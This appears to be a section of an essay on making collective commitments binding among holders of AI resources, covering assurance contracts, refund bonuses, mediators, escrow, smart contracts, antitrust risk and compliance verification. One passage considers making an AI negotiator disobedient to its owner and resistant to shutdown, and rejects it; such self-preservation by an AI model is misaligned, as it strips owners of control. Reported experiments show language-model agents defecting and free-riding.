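Tabarrok's contract becomes stronger when a group can exclude outsiders from what it builds. If only signers could ever use a rival computing service, every holder who valued it above the price would sign, whatever the threshold. But late-comers are hard to keep out, because once the service is running, its owners would usually rather sell access to a hold-out than turn the money away. *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem* (Ellingsen and Paltseva, 2011) describes how some people profit by skipping the stage at which the group provides an excludable good and negotiating access afterwards.

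### Who would fund the bonus?

In Tabarrok's basic model, a profit-seeking entrepreneur can keep nearly the whole surplus. The entrepreneur knows that each holder values success at 3, so it can set the threshold at 100 and the price just under 3, collecting almost 300 for an effort that costs 60. Competition between entrepreneurs would push the price down towards the cost.

This works much less well when the organiser does not know what success is worth to each holder. Tabarrok considered the case where each person's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The organiser then does best to require about half the group to sign, and the contract succeeds about half the time. He stated that expected profit would grow in proportion to the group's size. The essay *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* disputes this and derives growth with the square root of the group's size.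 Under its formula, the organiser can expect to take in about 2 units, after bonuses and before the cost of the project, from 100 people whose combined benefit averages 50, and only about 20 from 10,000 people whose combined benefit averages 5,000.

The cause is that each person is less likely to be pivotal as the group grows, as in Mailath and Postlewaite's theorem. A reader of the essay, who had worked on the same mathematics, concluded that little revenue can be raised once a group is much larger than 100 and that "you still need a benefactor". The problem goes away if everyone's value is above a known minimum. For example, when values range from 1 to 2, an organiser can charge 0.999 and raise nearly that much from each person.

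A coalition of holders with uncertain stakes would probably need a sponsor, such as a foundation, a friendly government or a holder with far more to lose than the others. With a bonus of 0.5 units per signer, the sponsor would have to set aside 29.5 units, enough to pay 59 signers if the coalition fell short, and would lose about 15 on average. It could limit its loss by offering a fixed pool. In *The Economics of the Asteroid Deflection Problem (Dominant Assurance Contracts)*, an organiser who wants ten villagers to pay for a road puts up $20, which those who pledged would share if the others did not pledge.

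Other designs require much more from a sponsor. *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl, 2018) proposed quadratic funding, in which a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions, and a sponsor makes up the difference. If 60 holders each gave one sixtieth of a unit, they would raise the 60 units they needed, but the sponsor would supply 59 of them.

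A bonus can also attract people who do not care about the project. One objection to the asteroid essay was that they may pledge in the hope that it fails, and may even try to sabotage it. The dominant actor would have the strongest motive to do this.

### Evidence from experiments and crowdfunding

In 1989 Mark Bagnoli and Barton Lipman formalized the refund idea as a game in which people contribute any amount they like towards a target and get it back if the total falls short. Experimenters call the target a provision point. Bagnoli and Michael McKee soon tested the game in small groups, which usually reached the target.

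Later experiments have given less support to plain refunds and more to bonuses. *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2021) compared ordinary assurance contracts with contracts that pay contributors a bonus if the fundraising fails. According to a commenter in *alex tabarrok advocates for crowdfunding systems with refund*, the published success rates were 44 per cent for the ordinary contract and 61 and 67 per cent for two of the bonus schemes. The paper also found that paying the bonus only to early contributors worked as well as paying it to everyone, which makes the scheme cheaper.

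Those figures show a smaller improvement than some earlier summaries did. An undated talk abstract by Cason and colleagues says that the best designs nearly doubled the success rate and paid for themselves even after failed campaigns. In the published results, the rate rose by about half, from 44 to 67 per cent. Tabarrok told the commenter that his older slides came from an earlier version of the paper and that the published numbers are definitive. Foresight Institute's *Dominant Assurance Contracts* reports that organisers had to pay the bonuses about 33 per cent of the time.

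A newer experiment, which Tabarrok describes in Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026), comes closer to the holders' situation because players could earn more by holding out while others sold. Each player owned an asset and decided every round whether to accept an offer for it, and the sale went through only if enough owners accepted. In the second half of the sessions, owners with a refund bonus made 35 per cent more sales than owners without one and reached the threshold nearly twice as often.

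These are small stakes in a laboratory, where nobody doubts that the experimenter will pay the bonus. Crowdfunding is the biggest test of plain assurance contracts outside the laboratory. Kickstarter backers pay only if a project meets its target, and roughly four in ten projects succeed. Tabarrok, in *Alex Tabarrok's Forthcoming or Published Papers*, attributes many of the failures to the contract, since contributors who wait to see what others do can all end up waiting. Other campaigns fail because too few people want the product. Most Kickstarter backers also receive something that non-backers do not, which makes their decision easier than a holder's.

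### A compact among American states

The National Popular Vote Interstate Compact is a long-running example from politics. A state that joins promises to give its electors to whichever presidential candidate wins the most votes nationwide. The promise takes effect only when the members together hold 270 of the 538 electoral votes, enough to decide the election. Maryland joined first, in 2007. By the end of 2025, seventeen states and the District of Columbia had joined. Together they held 209 electoral votes, 61 short of the threshold.

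States give up almost nothing by joining the compact early, because they keep choosing their electors in the old way until the threshold is reached. This has allowed them to sign years apart. The threshold counts electoral votes instead of members, so California, with 54, brings the compact a fifth of the way to its target. A coalition of AI holders could similarly count computing power or market share, which would suit a group whose members differ greatly in size.

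The compact cannot recruit states that expect to lose by it. Its members have nearly all been states that usually vote for Democrats, and the remaining electoral votes it needs have to come largely from states where support is weaker. Staying out is also easy, because the votes of a non-member state's residents would count in the national total anyway. No court has yet had to decide whether a member state could abandon its promise after a close election.

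### When signing is itself dangerous

An assurance contract can refund a signer's contribution if too few others join, but the signer has then revealed its opposition without gaining a coalition to protect it. A firm that rents its servers from the dominant actor may fear being identified as an opponent more than losing its contribution.

*Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device* (Cashman, 2026) proposes a Social Assurance Contract, in which people give signed permission to publish their names under an exact statement. A custodian keeps the names secret until enough people have signed to make publication safe, then publishes them all at once. If too few people sign, the custodian publishes none of the names. In the paper's example, a letter by university staff becomes public only when 200 of them have signed.

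Cashman compares the contract with speaking out openly. Some people, whom he calls the vanguard, will take part in either case, while the others are undecided. Each undecided person gains a fixed amount from being named in support and suffers retaliation that weakens as the published group grows. Under the contract, the gain and the retaliation apply only if the group reaches the threshold, but signing is a small burden whether it does or not.

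His main example translates easily to the hundred holders. Suppose 48 are committed and 22 are undecided. Being named is worth 0.4 to an undecided holder, and its loss from retaliation is 1 minus the coalition's share of all holders, or 0.4 in a coalition of sixty. Each holder has its own slightly inaccurate impression of how favourable conditions are. A holder on the verge of joining cannot tell whether the others are more or less optimistic than it is, so it treats every turnout among the 22 as equally likely.

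If the holder speaks openly, it can expect a coalition of about 59. Its expected loss from retaliation is then 0.41, slightly more than the 0.4 it gains, so it stays silent. Under a contract with a threshold of 60, names become public only if the coalition ends up between 60 and 70, which happens about 45 per cent of the time. In those cases the loss from retaliation averages 0.35, for a net gain of 0.05. Signing is therefore worth about 0.023, just above the 0.02 cost of signing, so the holder signs.

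Cashman puts conditions on a scale from 0 to 1. In his example, undecided people speak openly once conditions pass 0.643 and sign the contract once conditions pass 0.618. The contract makes a difference only in the narrow range between these values, where almost half the population is already committed. He says the argument needs these committed supporters, who must be able to reach the threshold alone when conditions are good enough. His result therefore doesn't cover a contract that starts with no committed supporters.

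The custodian must keep the names private and publish them only when the threshold is met. If it published failed lists too, signers would be worse off, by the cost of signing, than if they had spoken openly. Cashman also considers the risk that the custodian is a fraud who hands every name to the opponent. In the example above, a risk of about one in two hundred cancels the gain from signing. People who care more about being named can tolerate more doubt, but a little distrust is enough to keep a hesitant holder out. Splitting the custodian's job between several trustees, none of whom could read the encrypted names alone, would reduce the risk, though Cashman notes that someone still has to build and audit such a system.

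Some signers may also disown the statement as soon as it appears. If the coalition needs 60 lasting supporters, can rely on 40, and expects up to a fifth of the other signers to recant, Cashman's formula gives a threshold of 65.

Two of his assumptions are doubtful in a contest with a dominant actor. The contract helps only if a large group is harder to punish than a small one, which may be true of an employer that cannot dismiss half its staff but not of a cloud provider that can suspend sixty accounts as easily as one. The model also leaves out free-riding, because it assumes that a person who does not sign gains nothing when others publish, but the holders who stay out would still gain 3. Secrecy may therefore persuade holders who are afraid to join, while those who only want to avoid contributing still stay out.

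### What AI could add

AI delegates would help most immediately by making contracts cheaper to sign. In the example, a signing cost of 0.005 eliminates the 6 per cent equilibrium. If one unit were worth $1 million, that cost would be $5,000, half the price of the legal work that Krier expects AI agents to do for pennies. Delegates that could read and approve a contract for almost nothing would preserve the equilibrium. They would also let a sponsor's bonus go further, since less of it would be needed to cover signing costs.

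AI delegates could also handle conditions that a single threshold cannot express. One holder might join only if seventy others do, another only if its two main competitors sign, and a third only if the total computing power pledged exceeds some amount. Each delegate would turn its holder's wishes into a conditional commitment, and a mediator would look for the largest group whose conditions are all met.

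When every condition has the form "I will join if enough others do", the mediator can simply start with everyone and repeatedly remove those whose conditions fail. Suppose ten of the hundred refuse outright, leaving 90. Fifteen of those wanted at least 95 members, so they drop out. Five of the remaining 75 would join only alongside someone who has just left, so they drop out too. The conditions of the other 70 are met, and the mediator can bind them all at once. No holder has to move first or learn what the others demanded. Conditions of the opposite kind, such as refusing to join alongside a rival, can make the search for a coalition much harder, because removing one holder may satisfy another's condition.

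This procedure solves the assurance problem for holders with different needs, but it does not change the incentive to free-ride. The effort has seventy members, ten more than it requires, and a holder that suspects this can tell its delegate to set a condition that will not be met. Better prediction might help. The essay on scaling laws suggests, in a reply to a reader, that a very capable AI might predict people's values more accurately or use agents whose code can be inspected. An organiser could then invite only holders whose gain clearly exceeds the price, which is the case where refund bonuses work best, but the holders would be giving it a detailed picture of what each of them would pay.

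### One payment or a long struggle

Tabarrok limited his 1998 analysis to projects that come in one piece and whose necessary size people can estimate, such as a bridge, a lighthouse or a dike. Paying for a single court case fits that description. Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) makes a similar case for bridges, harbours and canals, but adds that fleets and armies "may require different institutions". Restraining a dominant actor could easily have more in common with fleets and armies than with bridges, harbours and canals.

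An assurance contract settles only whether an effort starts, but a boycott or a rival computing service needs contributions month after month. When each of the 65 signers had a 99 per cent chance of delivering once, they were almost certain to produce the 60 deliveries needed. If 1 per cent of the members instead leave for good each month, only about 58 will remain after a year, and the effort will probably have failed. Members will not get back the money they have spent by then, because the refund applied only until the threshold was reached.

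The coalition could sign a new assurance contract every month, with contributions refunded if too few members renew. This would limit each member's loss to one month's contribution, but every month any member could leave and let the others contribute, and the dominant actor could try to bribe one of them. A contract that binds everyone for a year avoids these repeated decisions, but each member would have to promise far more at the outset, and the others would need some way to enforce that promise.

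The threshold needed may also rise, because a dominant actor that learns of sixty signatures can cut its prices or add computing power until sixty are no longer enough. Holders who expect this would want a higher threshold from the start, but recruiting more of them gives the dominant actor more time to respond.

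## Making promises binding: contracts, escrow and delegated decisions

A year-long contract helps only if members keep to it when contributing becomes inconvenient. A member may sign sincerely, but the others can predict that it will later be tempted to stop contributing, and they face the same temptation.

A promise is credible if keeping it will be the promiser's best choice when the time comes, or if breaking it is impossible. Being sincere when signing does not ensure either. The coalition therefore has to make breaking the promise worse for the member than keeping it, or take the decision away from the member.

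### Three ways to bind two players

Game theorists study this problem with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, use a version in which cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 2:

| Player's choice | Payoff if the other cooperates | Payoff if the other defects |
|---|---|---|
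| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

Defecting earns 1 more whatever the other player does. Two self-interested players therefore end up with 1 each, although both would prefer 2. Exchanging promises beforehand doesn't change this if either player can break its promise without penalty.

Payments that depend on what the players do can change this. Suppose both sign a contract under which anyone who cooperates collects 1.5 from the other. If both cooperate, the payments cancel out and each keeps 2. If only one cooperates, the defector gets 1.5 instead of 3, and the cooperator gets 1.5 instead of 0. Cooperating is now the better choice whatever the other player does. Any payment above 1 would work, because a player gains 1 by defecting.

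The players could instead hand their decisions to a mediator that acts for them under a published rule. If both hand over their decisions, the mediator cooperates for both. If only one does, it defects for that player. When the other player has handed over its decision, a player gets 2 by doing the same and at most 1 by staying out. When the other player stays out, handing over is no worse than deciding alone, because the mediator defects, as the player would have done. Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz analysed such mediators in 2009. A year later Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai and colleagues proved that two players who can make suitable conditional commitments can reach, in equilibrium, any feasible outcome that gives each at least what it could secure alone.

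In 2004 Tennenholtz proposed a device that needs no third party to make the choice. Each player submits a program that will decide for it, and each program can read the other's text before deciding. If both submit the instruction "if the other program is identical to this one, cooperate; otherwise defect", the programs cooperate and each player earns 2. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the first player gets at most 1.

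This version is brittle because one extra space in a program's text makes it count as different, even if it behaves identically. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) describe programs that simulate each other instead, which would tolerate differences in wording. AI delegates are harder to inspect because nobody can yet reliably predict what a large neural network will do by reading its billions of numbers. Each player would also need proof that the program it inspected is the one that will run, which is a problem for compliance checks.

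### From two players to a hundred

These devices become more expensive as the group grows, some much faster than others. Willis and colleagues study contracts in which the players swap fixed shares of their future income, so each has a stake in the others' success. In their prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating gives the other player 3 instead of 2, both players cooperate once each hands over more than a quarter of its income. The contract depends only on what each player earns, so it doesn't have to define cooperation.

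The trouble comes when the benefit of cooperating spreads across a whole group. Suppose each of n players keeps a share s of its income and divides the rest equally among the others. Cooperating costs a player 1 and brings the others 3 in total. The player cooperates only if its slice of that 3 outweighs its share of the lost 1:

3 × (1 − s)/(n − 1) > s, which means s < 3/(n + 2).

Willis and colleagues found that with three players, each can keep just under 60 per cent of its income. With a hundred, each could keep less than 3 per cent, and firms willing to give away that much could merge instead. Sharing income suits holders who each depend mainly on one other, such as firms in a supply chain. In a three-player example where each player's cooperation benefits only the next player, Willis and colleagues found that each could still keep three quarters.

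A penalty for failing to contribute avoids this problem because it only has to exceed the 1 that a member saves, however large the group is. But the coalition must then establish what each member did, which is harder than reading its accounts.

An assurance contract with a threshold of 100 fails because 99 signers would rather go ahead than give up. A mediator acting for the holders could solve this problem by contributing only if all 100 hand over their decisions, then picking 60 contributors at random, which would give each holder an expected gain of 2.4. A holder that stayed out would get nothing. But one refusal or lost password would destroy a surplus of 240, and the other 99 would plead with the mediator to relent. It would have to keep to its rule whether they pleaded separately or together. If it instead went ahead whenever 60 handed over their decisions, holders would again do better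 by staying out.

### What AI agents did with these devices

Tewolde and colleagues ran the broadest test so far of whether language models can use such devices. They tested six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without its reasoning mode, counted as two. The models played four games: the prisoner's dilemma, a price-undercutting game called the traveller's dilemma, a game about trusting a partner with an investment, and a public goods game in which three players equally split 1.5 times their total contributions. Each model was told to maximise its own points. Together they made more than 50,000 decisions.

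The agents played every game first with no device, then with each of several devices. Under repetition, the same players met repeatedly and saw what had happened in the previous three rounds. Under reputation, they changed partners every round but could see the new partner's record. Some agents saw only the partner's own games, while others also saw how the partner's earlier partners had behaved. For mediation and contracts, each agent proposed a design, all of them voted, and they played under the winning design.

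The table gives average payoffs on a scale where 0 is what players earn if everyone defects and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates. The last two columns give results for single games on the same scale.

| Device | All four games | Prisoner's dilemma (2 players) | Public goods (3 players) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.33 |
| Reputation, partner's own games | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
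| Reputation, longer chain of records | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.88 |

Without a device to make promises binding, the newer models defected almost all the time, whether or not they used reasoning. Only GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated more often, about half the time in most games. A coalition whose members send capable, loyal delegates can therefore expect those delegates to free-ride at almost every opportunity.

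Contracts did best overall, and their lead was widest in the public goods game, which most resembles the holders' situation. Results for repetition and mediation were more than a third lower there than in the prisoner's dilemma. Mediation did worse partly because some proposals were badly designed and partly because the weaker models did not consistently hand over their decisions, even when this was clearly in their interest. One good proposal was often enough for the whole group, so a coalition may not need every delegate to be a skilled designer.

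Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what would happen if users gradually moved to whichever models earned more. Under repetition, mediation and contracts, payoffs rose to 0.99 or higher, because the models that kept defecting or misread the rules lost users. Without any such mechanism, payoffs fell to 0.02. Selecting the models that earned more therefore strengthened cooperation when the rules rewarded it, which is encouraging for a coalition whose members keep upgrading their delegates.

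Contracts also shifted payoffs between players. In the public goods game, the small Qwen model averaged 1.78 points under contracts, more than the 1.5 it would have earned had everyone cooperated, while Claude averaged 0.85, less than the 1 it would have earned had everyone defected. The margins of error were wide, but Tewolde and colleagues remark that Claude could be too generous under contracts. A holder would want to check that its delegate had not secured the others' cooperation by leaving the holder worse off.

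These experiments did not test a coalition under pressure. They had at most three players, and nobody outside the game offered the players money to defect. The software also enforced every contract and carried out every mediator's rule perfectly, so the agents never had to consider whether a promise would be kept. Even perfect enforcement does not guarantee cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues prove that each kind of device they study can support full cooperation in equilibrium, given enough future rounds and, where the device depends on records, complete enough records. They add that universal defection remains an equilibrium, since an agent that expects the others to reject a contract has no reason to accept it.

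### The delegate that its owner can overrule

Outside a laboratory, somebody has to do what the software did in those experiments. A holder's own AI delegate is poorly suited to the job because the holder runs it. The holder could instruct the delegate to contribute every month and ignore any later order to stop, and could show the other members the instruction, but it could still shut the delegate down. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about commitments that rest on changing an agent's weights so that it will take the promised action.

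An AI negotiator that obeys its owner is no more credible than the owner. It can convey a promise faster and word it more exactly, but the owner can still order it to break the promise when it comes due. Making the negotiator disobedient would be a poor remedy, because an AI system that resists being switched off is dangerous for other reasons, and its owner could still cut off its power or its bank account. It is safer to keep the negotiator obedient and put something else beyond the owner's reach, such as money held in escrow.

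Money is the simplest thing to put there. Each member could pay a deposit into escrow, which it gets back if it delivers and forfeits if not. A member that stops contributing saves 1, so if the coalition detects a breach with probability r, the deposit d must satisfy

r × d > 1.

If the coalition catches every breach, a deposit slightly above 1 is enough. If it catches four in five, the deposit must exceed 1.25, and a coalition of 65 has to lock up more than 81 units. If it catches half, the deposit must exceed 2 and the total 130, about twice what the members are contributing. At 5 per cent a year, locking up 1.25 costs a member about 0.06, which is small beside a gain of 2, though a member short of cash may be unable to raise the deposit. These figures cover only the saving of 1, so if the dominant actor pays a member to leave, the deposit has to cover that payment too.

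A mediator can change what firms do by promising a payment it never has to make. Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, describe two firms choosing a format for their agents' talks. One firm prefers ordinary language and the other a structured format, and each loses 2 if their choices differ. A mediator promises a bonus of 8 to a firm that chooses ordinary language when the other does not. Ordinary language then becomes the better choice for both firms, so both choose it and the mediator pays nothing. Madmon and Tennenholtz caution that many decentralised settings have no central authority to make or enforce such payments. The firms also have to believe that the mediator has the 8, which is another reason to use escrow.

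A notice period lets a coalition use a smaller deposit. Suppose each member pays its 1 unit in twelve monthly instalments. A member that leaves after the first month saves about 0.92, so a deposit meant to hold it for the full year would have to exceed that. If members may leave on three months' notice, the deposit needs to cover only the three instalments due during that time, or 0.25. The coalition can no longer hold anyone for a year, but it learns of a shortfall three months ahead and can look for replacements. The National Popular Vote compact has a similar rule. A state that withdraws within the last six months of a president's term remains bound until the next president has qualified for office, so a member cannot legally leave in those months to avoid a result it dislikes.

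### Smart contracts and the world outside the ledger

A smart contract can replace the escrow agent when the promise is to pay money. Each member sends its deposit to the contract and pays monthly instalments into a common fund on the same blockchain. The contract returns the deposit after the twelfth instalment, or divides it among the other members if an instalment is missing. Chan and colleagues note that agents can use existing smart contract technology for such agreements, because a counterparty can read the code and verify the commitment.

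Most of what the hundred holders might promise would happen off the blockchain, which does not record whether a member has stopped selling data to the dominant actor or has run the promised work on its servers. Chan and colleagues conclude that smart contracts do not apply to such terms without a reliable digital link to the facts. The coalition could appoint someone to report the facts to the smart contract, but whoever controls the reports would then control the deposits, and the members would again have to trust an institution.

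The program also cannot force a member to keep its promise. It can take 1.25 units from a member that withdraws its servers, but it cannot switch the servers back on. The money is enough if the coalition can rent equivalent computing power with it. If only the dominant actor has spare capacity, the coalition keeps the deposit but cannot run a rival service.

Even on a public ledger, a determined majority of the network can overturn what a program has done. In 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund run by smart contracts on Ethereum, and diverted about 3.6 million ether, the network's currency. Most of the network then adopted a change that returned the money to investors, and the investors welcomed the change.

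A commitment that nobody can undo binds a member to its AI delegate's mistakes, such as the loss-making contracts that the weakest models accepted in Liang and Xu's experiments. Chan and colleagues recommend developing rollbacks, tools that void or undo an agent's actions, as a safeguard against errors. But if a member can undo its pledge at any time, the others can't rely on it. A coalition could make each pledge binding a week after the delegate signs it. The member would have time to catch an error while the coalition was still counting pledges, and would lose the right to undo the pledge before anyone else relied on it.

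### Courts, and who will pay to use them

When a program can't enforce a promise, the usual answer is a legal contract, which an AI delegate can make in much of the world. In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, recognises contracts that electronic agents form even if no person reviewed their actions. The coalition must still know whom to sue, and Chan and colleagues propose tying each agent to a legal identity, as a number plate ties a car to its owner.

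Suing has a free-rider problem of its own. When one of 65 members stops contributing, the effort continues, so no other member loses much. Each wants the defaulter punished but would rather someone else paid for the lawsuit. Tewolde and colleagues call such players second-order free-riders. The coalition can avoid the problem by appointing a trustee with a duty to sue and the right to cover its costs from forfeited deposits.

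Courts will not enforce an illegal agreement, and a coalition's agreement could well violate competition law. In 1983 a group of private lawyers who regularly defended poor clients in Washington, DC, refused new cases until the city raised their fees. The city was the only buyer of their services, and it gave in. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1990 that the boycott was illegal price-fixing, whatever the merits of the lawyers' cause. A hundred AI holders that jointly refused to sell data to the dominant actor until it paid more would risk the same ruling. American law exempts labour unions and farmers' cooperatives from many of these restrictions, but it has no equivalent exemption for AI holders.

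An AI mediator could add to the antitrust risk. In 2024, the US Justice Department and several states sued RealPage, a software company, alleging that competing landlords gave it confidential rent data and that its algorithm used the data to recommend prices to all of them. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage agreed to accept a monitor and to stop using competitors' current private data to recommend rents. It did not admit wrongdoing. An AI mediator that receives each holder's confidential figures and then proposes terms to all of them would work similarly. If the holders compete with each other, a prosecutor could ask how the terms affect their prices.

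A federal appeals court held in a 2025 case about Las Vegas hotels that competitors do not restrain trade merely by licensing the same pricing software. The software in that case did not pool their confidential information. A mediator would be safer if it handled costs and contributions, kept prices out of the talks, and never passed one competitor's figures to another. American courts also generally protect competitors who jointly petition the government or bring a genuine lawsuit. The joint court case, which was the easiest project for the holders to fund, is therefore also among the legally safest, while a boycott is among the riskiest.

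A smart contract would let members enforce an illegal boycott without a court, but they would be publishing the evidence against themselves on a permanent public record.

Leading AI companies have asked for relief from the same laws so that they can coordinate on safety. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose another way to structure the talks. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that limits on the pace of development would entrench the largest firms, because new ones could not afford to comply with the rules. These criticisms apply to any coalition, because outsiders will find it hard to tell an agreement to restrain a dominant actor from an agreement to share its market. An exemption for the leading developers would also do little for smaller holders who might want to restrain one of them.

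### When no court stands above the parties

All these legal devices assume an enforcer stronger than the parties. The economist Daron Acemoglu explained in 2003 why that assumption fails in politics. If the Coase theorem applied there, a ruler whose policies did more harm than good would accept payment to change them. Such deals are rare, he argued, because those in power cannot bind themselves and no outsider can enforce a contract against them.

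Suppose the dominant actor is a state, and restraint would cost it 100 but be worth 300 in total to the hundred holders. A payment of 200 would leave each side 100 better off. But if the holders pay first, the state can keep the 200 and save the 100 by abandoning its restraint. If the state permanently gives up its advantage before it is paid, the holders can keep their 200. Both sides can foresee this, so the deal never happens, even if AI delegates could draft it cheaply.

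Breaking the exchange into small steps reduces what either side can steal at once. But if both sides know which step is the last, whoever moves second in that step has no reason to keep its word. That makes the step before it unsafe too, and so on back to the first. Repetition supports cooperation when neither side knows when the dealings will end, but a state that expects one more year of AI progress to put it permanently ahead knows fairly well when it will stop needing the others' goodwill.

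A state can put assets beyond its own control only by putting them within reach of other states. In 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russian central bank reserves held abroad. Any state that might later want to break a promise could learn from this to keep less money abroad.

The same weakness affects a coalition whose members include states. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal. North Korea gave notice in 1993 and suspended the withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it needed to give only one more day's notice, and it left. Other governments disputed its reading of the treaty, but no court could compel it to stay. States keep promises to each other mainly because breaking them would harm their other dealings, and a dominant actor may be the one party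 that can withstand that harm.

### The companies' pledges of September 2026

AI companies have recently provided a test of promises without enforcement. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI companies must slow the improvement of their models. According to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, he proposed independent evaluators with the same access as employees, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and later an international agreement that would include authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the evaluators. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised that his company would do the same, and Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right". According to Outlook India, neither reply endorsed the whole plan.

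These were matching promises but not conditional commitments. Anthropic did not say its pledge would lapse if OpenAI failed to act, and neither company put up a deposit or gave an outsider the right to sue. No one had settled what employee-level access meant, either. Six days after the essay, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. It also acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

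Anthropic has since kept much of its promise. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) reported that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, but not to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic says that it can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly challenge, but cannot veto METR's findings. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish.

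OpenAI has done less. On 16 November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models. The AI commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but judged that the arrangement falls well short of Altman's pledge. Apollo will have a team of six inside the company for four months, and Transluce's first engagement lasts six weeks. The evaluators have no access to internal messaging and can talk to only some staff, and none of the projects examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed saw the agreements as a retreat from the pledge. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on outside evaluation that both companies had signed, and did not mention Altman's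 12 September pledge.

The pledges had some effect, since both companies now admit outsiders whom no law required them to admit. If anything held the companies to their pledges, it was reputation. Amodei, for example, says he asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Reputation was the weakest of the devices that Tewolde and colleagues tested, although their anonymous games provide little evidence about two famous firms under constant press attention. Reputation works best when outsiders agree on what a company promised, but here each company could decide for itself what its words had meant.

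The evaluators are not independent enforcers either, because the companies choose them and control the systems they work on. Letting METR publish without Anthropic's approval comes closest to taking something out of a company's control, because Anthropic cannot take back a published finding.

These companies are rivals near the top of the industry, and they were not trying to check a stronger actor. But they had advantages that a coalition of a hundred would lack. They were few, they had made their promises in public, and keeping those promises was a small burden compared with slowing their research. The harder parts of Amodei's plan, which would reduce the companies' market share, remain proposals. In his September essay, he called regulation the most effective method because it also covers companies that will not cooperate voluntarily. In November, Amodei (2026) set out principles for legislation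 alongside Anthropic's voluntary steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

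## Automated compliance checks: what can be verified, and at what risk

A deposit of 1.25 units deters a member that would save 1 unit by cheating if the coalition catches cheating more than 80% of the time. Its ability to do so depends largely on what the members have promised.

Payments are the easiest promises to check, because the money either reaches the common fund or it doesn't. Computation is nearly as easy to check if the servers keep a log that their owner cannot alter. A promise to stop supplying the dominant actor is harder, since the coalition has to establish that something did not happen. Effort and loyalty are the hardest, because a member can give a joint project its weakest engineers, or quietly lobby against it, without breaking any term that a program could test.

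| Promise | Evidence | How a member could still cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Pay into a common fund | The fund's account | Almost no way |
| Run agreed work on its own servers | Signed logs of the computation | Run work that looks right but is useless |
| Refuse to supply the dominant actor | Sales records, the location of chips | Sell through a middleman, or keep the sale off the books |
| Make a real effort and stay loyal | The judgement of people who know the member | Do the minimum |

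*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) shows why refusals cause so much trouble. It divides the task of checking other states' large-scale use of AI chips into four tests: whether a party did the work it declared, whether that work followed the rules, whether its known data centres also did undeclared work, and whether it has hidden data centres. A cheat will choose whichever of the four the checks cover worst, so the chance of catching it is roughly that of the weakest test. If three tests catch 95 per cent of cheats but the search for hidden data centres catches only 30 per cent, the deposit must exceed 3.3 units, compared with 1.05 if all four caught 95 per cent.

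A member that promised to run certain work has to pass only the first two tests, while one that promised not to supply someone has to pass all four. A coalition can sometimes avoid the two extra tests by replacing a refusal with a positive duty. For example, instead of promising never to rent servers to the dominant actor, a member could promise to rent 90 per cent of its capacity to the coalition. Servers that are busy with the coalition's work cannot also serve the dominant actor. This doesn't work for data, which a member can copy and sell to both sides.

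Export controls on AI chips are the closest existing case of a refusal to supply. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes remote video inspections of data centres, and walkthroughs in which an auditor directs the camera, as relatively established ways to confirm where restricted chips are. Both are fairly invasive, and they can detect violations but not enforce the controls. They also depend on the chips being physical objects, so they would not work for sales of data.

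### Facts that hardware can attest, and findings that need a judge

Even good evidence may not settle whether a member broke its promise. Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, propose a scheme in which the people affected by an AI agent decide together whether it may keep running, and its operator posts a bond against harm. Secure hardware can attest which model ran, how much computing it used, and whether it kept to its approved tools, but not whether the agent harmed anyone. The operator therefore has a period in which to challenge an allegation of harm, and either side can appeal to a slower, more trusted process. The operator loses its bond only if the finding of harm survives.

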